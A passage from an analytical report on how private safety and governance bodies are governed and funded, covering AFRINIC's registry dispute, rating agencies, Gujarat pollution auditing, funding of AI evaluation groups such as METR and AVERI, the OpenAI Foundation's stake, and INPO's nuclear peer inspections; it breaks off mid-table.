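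The Forest Stewardship Council gives its chambers equal votes, but those votes decide only what the rules say, not how certifiers apply them. Greenpeace International, an early supporter, left in 2018 because it thought certification protected forests in some regions but not in others. No voting system in the general assembly can stop certifiers from depending on the companies that pay them.

### AFRINIC and the member that took it to court

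AFRINIC hands out internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region and records who may use them. It is one of five such registries worldwide. In the student research project *AfriNIC*, Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) point out that the registry serves a whole continent but is legally a private company in Mauritius, with no immunity from the courts there.

Resource members are the networks that hold addresses, and each has one vote in board elections, however many addresses it holds. Registered members are members under company law, which gives them further rights, and they are normally the directors. The board can end the membership of a network that breaks the rules, and the network must then return its addresses.

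Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC gave about 6.3 million IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company that the businessman Lu Heng controls. IPv4 is the older type of address and has run short. CircleID's *Afrinic Faces Receivership Amidst Legal Battles* (2023) put the market price at around $50 each, which would make the addresses worth about $315 million. It also reported that insiders disagreed about whether the company had misrepresented anything in its applications.

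In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaching its agreement and moved to take the addresses back. The company went to court, and in July it obtained an order freezing money in AFRINIC's bank accounts, but the court declared the order void in October. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 cases between June 2020 and October 2023, of which Cloud Innovation started 32. In one it asked for $1.8 billion in compensation, and in another it tried to seize all 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet handed out. Cloud Innovation lost or withdrew many of these cases, but AFRINIC says the litigation has cost it millions of dollars.

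From 2022 until September 2025, AFRINIC had no functioning board because the lawsuits delayed elections and too few directors remained to make valid decisions. On 12 September 2023, the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver. ICANN (2023), which coordinates internet names and numbers worldwide, said his job was to preserve the status quo, hold a board election and get a chief executive appointed. A second receiver took over in February 2025.

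ISPA (2025), the association of South African internet providers, reported that people arrived at AFRINIC's June 2025 election with more than 800 powers of attorney, although AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members. At least one member came to vote and found that somebody had already voted in its name, using a power of attorney it had never given. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025), written just before the in-person vote, had accused an advocacy group of Lu Heng's of campaigning to sway and sometimes buy votes. It also blamed long-standing corruption inside AFRINIC.

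The receiver annulled the result two days later. According to ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), he banned powers of attorney for the new election, moved all voting online and planned to publish the name of each member's voter so that members could spot an impostor. That election ended on 12 September 2025 and produced a board.

The dispute over AFRINIC continued. Cloud Innovation had asked the court in July 2025 to wind AFRINIC up, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that depend on it. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by giving AFRINIC a legal status that shields it while an inspector investigates. By March 2026 Cloud Innovation was also challenging the directors' election, opposing the receiver's request to step down and objecting to any change in the bylaws. In May, AFRINIC (2026) announced that the court had let ICANN join the winding-up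 case. In August the board named a chief executive to start in January 2027, but it needed the receiver's consent to do so, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026).

The latest dispute over rank concerns an entry that appeared in the Mauritian company register on 9 October 2026 and made Cloud Innovation a member of AFRINIC under company law. Nkosi (2026) sets out both positions in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*. The company relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that it be added to the register. AFRINIC relies on a ruling eight days later that described the company as simply a resource member, and it has demanded that the registrar remove the entry. The outcome could affect who may vote and appoint directors.

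In mid-November 2026, AFRINIC had both an elected board and a receiver, and it was still holding policy meetings. The winding-up case may return to court in February 2027, but CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* attributes that date to an unnamed judge and reports finding no published order that sets it.

In August 2026, AFRINIC consulted members on a draft *Proposed Amended Constitution* that would settle some of this. Only a person serving as a director could be a registered member, which would rule out companies. AFRINIC would have to offer an appeal to members it suspends or expels, and publish its reasons. But the draft would let the board bring back proxy voting in board elections. The board would also call the annual meeting and appoint the committee that vets candidates, so if AFRINIC lost its board again, it might again need a court to appoint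 someone to run an election.

### Comparing the voting rules

Take a body with 20 member firms. Three large ones pay 20 each in fees, and the other 17 pay 1 each.

| Who decides | The three large firms' share of the vote | Failure it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, one vote each | 15% | Capture by whoever gathers the most votes | AFRINIC |
| Members, with votes in proportion to fees | 78% | Rule by the largest payers | APNIC, in part |
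| Three equal chambers, with firms in one | 5% | Deadlock | Forest Stewardship Council |
| A board that chooses its own members | None | Insularity | Red Cross committee |

APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, gives members in its highest fee tier 64 votes and the smallest members one or two. A reasonable argument for weighted votes is that large members pay most of the costs, have the most at stake, and may leave if small members can outvote them. In a safety body, though, votes in proportion to fees would let the largest payers write their own rules, and these will often be the firms whose mistakes could do the most damage.

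Giving each member one vote avoids that, but a member's voting power then doesn't reflect how much it has at stake. Cloud Innovation had addresses worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the same single vote as a small university network. A member in that position has a strong motive to collect other members' votes, and it may not need many when many members don't take part. Equal voting also does nothing about the capture that is built into an industry association.

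Boards that choose their own members and chambers with equal voting power both prevent the industry from taking control by outnumbering other members. A self-chosen board can act quickly but may miss objections that none of its members would think of. Equal chambers ensure that someone raises those objections, but they may deadlock over them. A body can use different rules for different decisions, such as having chambers write standards and a small independent panel suspend a dangerous operation overnight. It can also add outsiders to an elected board, as FINRA does with its public seats.

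Elected boards, too, can become insular if the same people keep winning. Term limits are the usual remedy, but not every body has them. When APNIC (2025) proposed a three-term limit for its own council, it found that directors of ICANN and of the North American registry could serve no more than three consecutive terms, while the other three registries had no limit.

Elections cause a further problem when the board also penalizes members, because the members it may have to punish help choose it. AFRINIC's directors had to enforce the rules against a member that could campaign to replace them. Disciplinary panelists who serve one fixed term and cannot stand for the board would have less to fear from an angry member, although that member could still sue.

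A body that controls something its members depend on also needs a plan in case its board can no longer act. AFRINIC's board shrank until it could not act, and three years passed before members elected a new one. The internet registries have since been drafting common rules, and NRO's *RIR Governance Document* includes terms for removing a registry from its role and for maintaining its services in an emergency.

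## Money: dues, fees, donations and earned assets

Voting rules may not protect a body's independence if funders without a vote can withdraw their money. No government can vote a member off the International Committee of the Red Cross, but governments provide most of its budget. When donations fell short in 2023, the committee had to save about 430 million Swiss francs and cut more than 1,500 jobs.

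Private governance bodies are funded by members' dues, fees for services, donations or earned assets, and many combine these sources. Earned assets are property or business income that a body owns and can use to support itself without asking members or donors for money.

| Source | Who can cut it off | How fast | What the body is tempted to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Members, above all the largest | Usually within a year | Large members' goodwill |
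| Fees | Each client | At the next contract | Its name for being easy to work with |
| Donations | Donors | When the current grant ends | The few biggest donors' goodwill |
| Earned assets | Markets, courts and governments | Rarely, but sometimes overnight | The value of the asset |

### What an endowment costs

A body that spends $100 million a year could fund itself indefinitely from an endowment, a fund that it invests and never uses up. If the investments earn 4% a year above inflation, it needs $2.5 billion, or 25 years' spending, in advance. Another body of the same size might instead receive $100 million every year from one donor and keep two years' spending, $200 million, in reserve. The second body is much cheaper to set up, and it can do the same work as long as the donor is happy.

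If the donor leaves, the second body can operate for two more years, or four if it halves its spending at once. The nearest equivalent for the endowed body is a market crash. A 30% fall would leave it with $1.75 billion, 4% of which is $70 million. It could cut its spending to that level, or keep spending $100 million a year and run out in about 30 years. Unlike a crash, a donor's departure may also be a response to a particular finding, and staff who know this may soften the finding before anyone asks them to.

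Very few new bodies can raise an endowment worth 25 times their annual spending, but a smaller one still helps. An endowment of $500 million would provide $20 million a year, enough to keep a core of investigators at work whatever the donors did. Having ten equal donors also helps, because losing one removes only a tenth of the budget, although donors who know one another may well leave together.

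### Dues

Members normally pay dues once a year and can stop paying by resigning. In the earlier example, where three large firms pay 20 each and 17 small ones pay 1 each, the body loses 26% of its income when one large firm resigns, even if every firm has an equal vote. Members can also underfund a body without leaving it, by voting for dues too low to pay for inspections.

Sometimes a payer withholds dues over a specific decision. The World Anti-Doping Agency is a private foundation under Swiss law that gets about half its dues from governments and half from the Olympic movement. The US government withheld its 2024 payment of about $3.6 million over the agency's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. The agency defended its handling and could manage without the money, about 6% of its budget. Managing without it might have been harder if the United States had been paying half.

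A governance body can weaken this kind of pressure by requiring long notice before a member leaves, or by capping the share of income that any one member provides. Dues are steadiest when members would lose more by leaving than by staying, as is the case at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States.

### Fees and the credit rating agencies

A certifier that refuses to certify a client may lose that client's fees and other clients' too, because firms can ask around about which certifiers are strict before choosing one.

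Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had this problem on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Until around 1970 they sold ratings to investors, but the main agencies then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. By the 2000s much of their growth came from bonds backed by pools of home loans, and a small number of investment banks arranged most of these. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies and use the one that offered the best rating. An agency that insisted on safer loans risked losing the bank's later bonds too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day. Of the securities that got the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded.

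The bad ratings were not necessarily due to bias, since the agencies also used models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

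In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment up front. The fee for a rating then depended less on the result, but the issuer still chose which agency to hire next time.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test of a deeper change comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 highly polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose the certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many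 auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

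The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
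| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fall just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The colleges' readings for the same pollutant that fall just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows show how auditors cheated. When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that most plants narrowly passed, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a spotless one. They reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. The new rules made false reports much rarer but did not end them.

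Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the reduction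 to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment could not show how much each change contributed, because every treated plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at these plants just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business, and without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

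A private body could copy the payment system fairly cheaply, since the flat fee was about $420 more per plant than the old price, not counting the repeat visits. The fall in pollution might be harder to reproduce. In the year before the trial, the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. A body that cannot punish anyone might get honest reports but little change in behaviour.

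In 2013, the researchers wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

### Donations

Some organisations that assess frontier AI developers try to avoid this conflict by relying on donations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of them, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative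 raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from people at the labs as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The present ban probably costs METR a lot of money, because many of the rich people who care most about its work are employees of AI companies. It will cost more if those companies go public and their staff can sell shares.

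Companies can still put pressure on METR without giving it money. They supply free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, for METR's evaluations and engineering, and they decide whether METR gets access that ordinary customers do not have. A company can withdraw free access much faster than a foundation can end a grant, which might take a year. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. She also said that fundraising limited METR's hiring, given what AI companies pay.

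AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has similar terms. It accepts free credits for using developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier models. Its principle is that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

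AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch, towards a target of $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years. At $6.5 million a year, the money raised would last about 14 months. To cover that annual budget from an endowment at a 4% draw, AVERI would need about $160 million. One of its donors is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and stands to gain if audits become common. This is a milder conflict of interest than taking money from the companies under audit, but it could affect what AVERI recommends.

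The research group Epoch AI accepts some company money. Its *Our funding* says that most of its income comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. The conflict of interest may matter less because Epoch AI mainly studies trends in AI and does not certify anybody's safety, but it also publishes benchmarks on which those companies compete.

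Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has to follow its rulings on individual posts. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to the trust, which pays the board's members and staff. In 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take back what it has put into the trust, so it cannot punish the board for one ruling by stopping next month's salaries.

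But the trust is a reserve that will run out. Facebook expected the first $130 million to last about six years, or roughly $22 million a year. An endowment would have needed some $550 million to pay that much. The trust therefore protects the board for years if it angers Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to renew its funding. The board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of its published cases, which suggests that the money has not made it timid. However, it chooses which cases to hear, and some of the decisions it overturned were plain mistakes that Meta readily admitted. Meta does not have to follow the board's advice on its general policies, where more money is at stake.

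### Estates and ship inspection

Earned assets offer more lasting protection, and the military orders of the Middle Ages had many of them. The Knights Templar and the Knights Hospitaller acquired farms, mills and houses across western Europe, mostly as gifts. Local branches managed the property and sent part of the income, often around a third, to headquarters in the eastern Mediterranean. An order could keep paying for castles and hospitals after its donors had died or lost interest, and no single ruler could cut off all of its income.

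A ruler could seize an order's property in his own kingdom, though, and had more to gain from a richer order. Philip IV of France, who was short of money, had the Templars arrested throughout his kingdom in October 1307. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and granted most of its property to the Hospitallers. Revolutionary France confiscated the Hospitallers' French estates in 1792, depriving them of much of their income, and Napoleon took Malta from the weakened order in 1798.

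The estates also changed the Hospitallers' purpose. Once senior knights could expect an estate, noble families had a reason to send younger sons into the order whether or not it needed more knights. By the eighteenth century the order's military work had shrunk, but its members still had the estates to protect.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity set up in 2012, has a modern version of this arrangement. It owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical standards. The company's profits and a separate investment portfolio pay for the charity's research and education on safety, including a worldwide survey of how people perceive and experience risk. No grant-maker can stop that work by withdrawing funds, and the company has no outside shareholders pressing for dividends.

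The charity's money still comes partly from shipowners, who pay for inspections and can switch to a competing inspector. Charitable ownership doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because a director of the charity might be slow to question a profitable client when the profits pay for safety research. Diversifying the charity's assets reduces this problem. In 2021 Lloyd's Register sold its business assurance arm, which audited companies' management systems, to a fund run by Goldman Sachs, so less of the charity's wealth now depends on selling inspections and audits.

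### UL and the .org registry

UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, began testing electrical products for fire risk in Chicago in 1894. For most of its history it was a non-profit that both wrote safety standards and sold tests against them. It finished separating these activities in 2022. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit, now writes the standards, a sister non-profit does research, and a company, UL Solutions, does the commercial testing. In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement raised about $950 million by selling part of its holding in UL Solutions on the New York Stock Exchange at $28 a share. If it invested that money and spent 4% of it a year, it could fund about $38 million of work annually.

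The non-profit UL Standards & Engagement kept most of the shares in UL Solutions, in a class with ten votes each, so it still controls the company. It could use that control to stop managers from testing less thoroughly. But when it writes a new standard, it can create demand for new tests, and as a shareholder it gets some of the profit. Its standards are drafted by committees that include manufacturers, officials and consumers, which makes it harder to favour UL Solutions openly. The greater remaining risk is that it will neglect hazards that nobody will pay to test for, since standards for them wouldn't raise the share price. Stock market investors add to the pressure because they expect the testing business to grow.

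The Internet Society tried to sell control of .org, the ending on web addresses that many charities use. The society is a non-profit that supports the engineers who write many of the internet's technical standards, and most of its income has come from .org. Its subsidiary, Public Interest Registry, took over .org in 2003 and by 2018 was collecting about $100 million a year in registration fees and passing nearly half of that to the society.

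In November 2019 the society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. It argued that depending on one business was risky. If it had invested the proceeds and drawn 4% a year, it would have received about $45 million annually, close to what it already received. From the society's side, the sale was a reasonable way to diversify its income.

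The Internet Society's proposed sale of the .org registry to Ethos Capital would have exposed the owners of some ten million .org addresses to the risk of higher fees. ICANN had lifted the cap on .org prices only months before, and Ethos planned to put $360 million of debt on the registry, which fees would have to repay. Charities protested, and Ethos offered to limit price rises for some years. California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale. ICANN did so in April 2020, and the Internet Society kept the registry.

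The Internet Society's financial interests had come into conflict with its mission. Its directors had a duty to secure its future, and they tried to do so by agreeing to sell control of the .org registry, which other non-profits relied on. An outsider could stop the sale only because the registry runs .org under a contract with ICANN. That contract also means that the society does not fully own the asset it depends on for income.

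### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with holdings worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

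The holdings date from a restructuring in October 2025, which left the foundation with a 26% stake when it closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also got a warrant that will bring it many more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. By June 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). A 26% stake would then be worth about $220 billion, though new investment has probably reduced the percentage.

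Spending 4% of $167 billion each year would pay for $6.7 billion of work. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, but it had owned its new stake for only the last two months of that year. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports. It has promised $25 billion in total for health research and for technical work on AI's risks. Much of its wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out. OpenAI loses money and is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so the foundation will have to sell shares or borrow against them to spend on this scale. In June 2026, the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which would make selling shares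 easier.

The OpenAI Foundation is rich enough that no donor can threaten it, but its wealth depends on the company it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give as the company succeeds. But if the foundation's safety committee held back a new model and the delay lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, some 40 times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors would not lose that money personally, so they would have less reason than an investor to avoid the delay. They would still have to weigh an uncertain danger against disease research that the money could have funded.

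When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of non-profits that watches the company, asked whether the foundation was independent of Altman.

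On paper, the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, under special rights that are separate from its ordinary shares. It might therefore be able to sell much of its stake and keep control. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, sold the drug company it wholly owned in stages between 1986 and 1995. It now has a broad mix of investments and no longer depends on one company's profits, but it gave up control of the company. If the OpenAI Foundation could sell its shares and keep its special rights, it would have less to lose by delaying a dangerous model. Buyers might pay less for the shares because the foundation would be more willing to delay a model.

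## Peer inspection and confidential grades in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets most of its money from the companies it inspects. A similar arrangement made credit rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient, yet people who want private bodies for other dangerous industries often cite INPO as the model. One difference is that American nuclear operators cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, because INPO is the only body of its kind in the country and a company that left would put its insurance at risk.

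On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after equipment failed and the operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission called for strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes the result as a surprising success for "communitarian" regulation, in which companies meet standards because of a shared morality and pressure from the rest of the industry. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when any of them could lose its reactors because of another's mistake.

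Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. INPO had 22 members in early 2025, according to its chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC is the federal agency that licenses reactors, and the convention is a treaty under which countries review one another's nuclear safety. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), written for an earlier review, gave the number as 27, and the industry has since consolidated. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises the board but has no vote on it.

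Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. INPO's budget rose from $81.6 million in 2007 to about $110 million now, but fell after adjusting for inflation. That is about $1.2 million a year for each of the country's 94 or so reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO therefore pays for itself if it prevents one shutdown per reactor every eight years.

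### From written standards to a grade

INPO draws up its standards with its members' help. The standards describe excellent operation and often go beyond what the law requires. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with specific federal rules, while INPO teams also judge broader matters, such as whether managers set high standards and whether the staff are self-critical.

Plants have to report their mishaps to INPO, which analyses them and warns other plants. In 2007 it was receiving more than 2,000 reports a year. One plant, for example, found damage to a cylinder that could have disabled an emergency diesel generator, and other plants were able to inspect theirs before anything failed. Members must act on the recommendations in warnings at INPO's two highest levels, and the next inspection team checks that they have.

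Inspections take place about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how they worked at the time, when the commission was considering a similar body for offshore drilling. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other companies who came for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. On site, it watched operators deal with simulated emergencies.

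INPO's peer inspectors had much less reason to be unfair than guild masters judging a future competitor, because most utilities in INPO's early years had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. Inspectors could also benefit by taking good ideas back to their own plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

Since 2021 INPO has matched the size of some visits to a plant's performance. A team of 18 to 25 still carries out each full peer review, but at the two-year mark between full reviews INPO sends a basic team of four, adding more people if the plant seems weak. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data, with one person responsible for about six plants.

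The grade dates from 1983, when INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators that included its judgement of every plant's overall performance. This judgement developed into a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). INPO tells the company's chief executive the grade in private when it presents the findings.

At a yearly conference, INPO's president shows the chief executives the grade for every site in a closed room. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it immediately. At the conference dinner, which more people attend, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 and does not mention the others. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1 and 40% to 50% had a 2. Only 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4, which was seven to ten sites out of 66, few enough for the other chief executives to question each one closely.

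The system seems to get senior managers' attention. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew how his company's two nuclear units were doing but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents in the same way, but INPO's grades come from inspectors who spend two weeks inside the plant rather than from the company's own assessment.

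### Pressure on a laggard

INPO usually responds to a weak plant first by sending specialists to help, often including someone from a plant that does the same job well. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive, and then with the company's board of directors. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership, which INPO had never done by 2007.

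Suspension from INPO would be costly because of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. NEIL pays for damage to plants and some of the cost of long outages, and federal rules normally require a reactor's owner to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for making the site safe after an accident. NEIL's staff can read INPO's grades and reports at INPO's office, and plants with better grades pay lower premiums. A company that leaves INPO has to show NEIL that it has equivalent oversight. No company had tried this by the time of the oil spill commission, which expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss dropping any company that did. Trout favours a mutual for frontier AI too. The other owners of a mutual pay for a careless member's accidents, so they have a reason not to insure it cheaply.

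The NRC adds to the pressure on plants because, unlike INPO, it can order a reactor to shut down. INPO keeps its findings about a plant between itself and the company, but if it discovers a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it must make sure the breach is reported. Some of INPO's work also has legal weight, because the NRC accepts training programmes as adequate if they are accredited by a board that INPO supports but does not control. Five people sit on the board at a time, and no more than two may come from utilities. In 2006 it renewed accreditation for 148 of 160 programmes and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants made expensive changes and kept their accreditation. Probation is a milder penalty than suspension from INPO, so the board can use it without starting a crisis.

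### Peach Bottom

INPO normally keeps its dealings with a failing plant secret, but one file became public. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The company's president passed the letter to the NRC with a reply accepting that management had failed (Austin 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
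| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the company's top two executives | |
| December 1985 | Inspects again, earlier than usual, and grades the plant 5 | |
| April to June 1986 | Checks progress, and Pate meets the executives privately | Criticises management and asks to see the chief executive |
| October to November 1986 | Inspects again and raises the grade to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive |
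| 31 March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August to September 1987 | Warns a committee of the company's board, then grades the plant 5 again | Questions the company's recovery plan |
| January 1988 | Writes to the company's board | |

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different cause. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on shift and told the company's managers. When that changed nothing, they told the NRC. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

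By then, INPO had been warning the company for more than two years. After the 1985 inspection, Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group, INPO listed 431 shortfalls and had seen some junior operators reading unauthorised material. But the engineers who exposed the sleeping worked alongside the operators every day, and operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of visiting inspectors.

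The oil spill commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have been the practice by 2010, but the reactors at Peach Bottom stayed in service for some 15 months after the inspection that led to the first 5. INPO may have had more success elsewhere. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, its chief executive told the commission in 2010 that INPO, in its first 15 years, had persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay opening them, until they fixed a safety problem.

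After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric told the NRC that the problem lay mainly with the plant. Pate told the company's board that it lay with headquarters, and a five-member industry panel agreed with him. The chief executive was unmoved, and at a meeting in October 1987 he asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In his January letter, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's other owners.

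Several top executives lost their jobs, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. The timing suggests that INPO's power depended on the NRC, although other companies took the episode as proof of INPO's own power. INPO had criticised the same managers since 1984, and they had responded with improvement plans. Its criticism threatened their jobs only once the plant was earning nothing and they needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

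### What secrecy costs

INPO keeps its reports private so that employees will speak frankly to inspectors. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The argument for secrecy is serious, since managers who expected to see their plant's faults in a newspaper would have good reason to hide them.

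But secrecy also prevents a plant's neighbours and ordinary investors from knowing that it has been graded 4. Even Peach Bottom's co-owners, all INPO members, depended on Philadelphia Electric to show them Pate's letter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too laxly, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because they would need the grades to check whether INPO is lenient with its largest funders or whether bad grades predict trouble.

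### The improvement since the 1980s

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began:

| | Early 1980s | 1995 | 2007 | End of 2024 |
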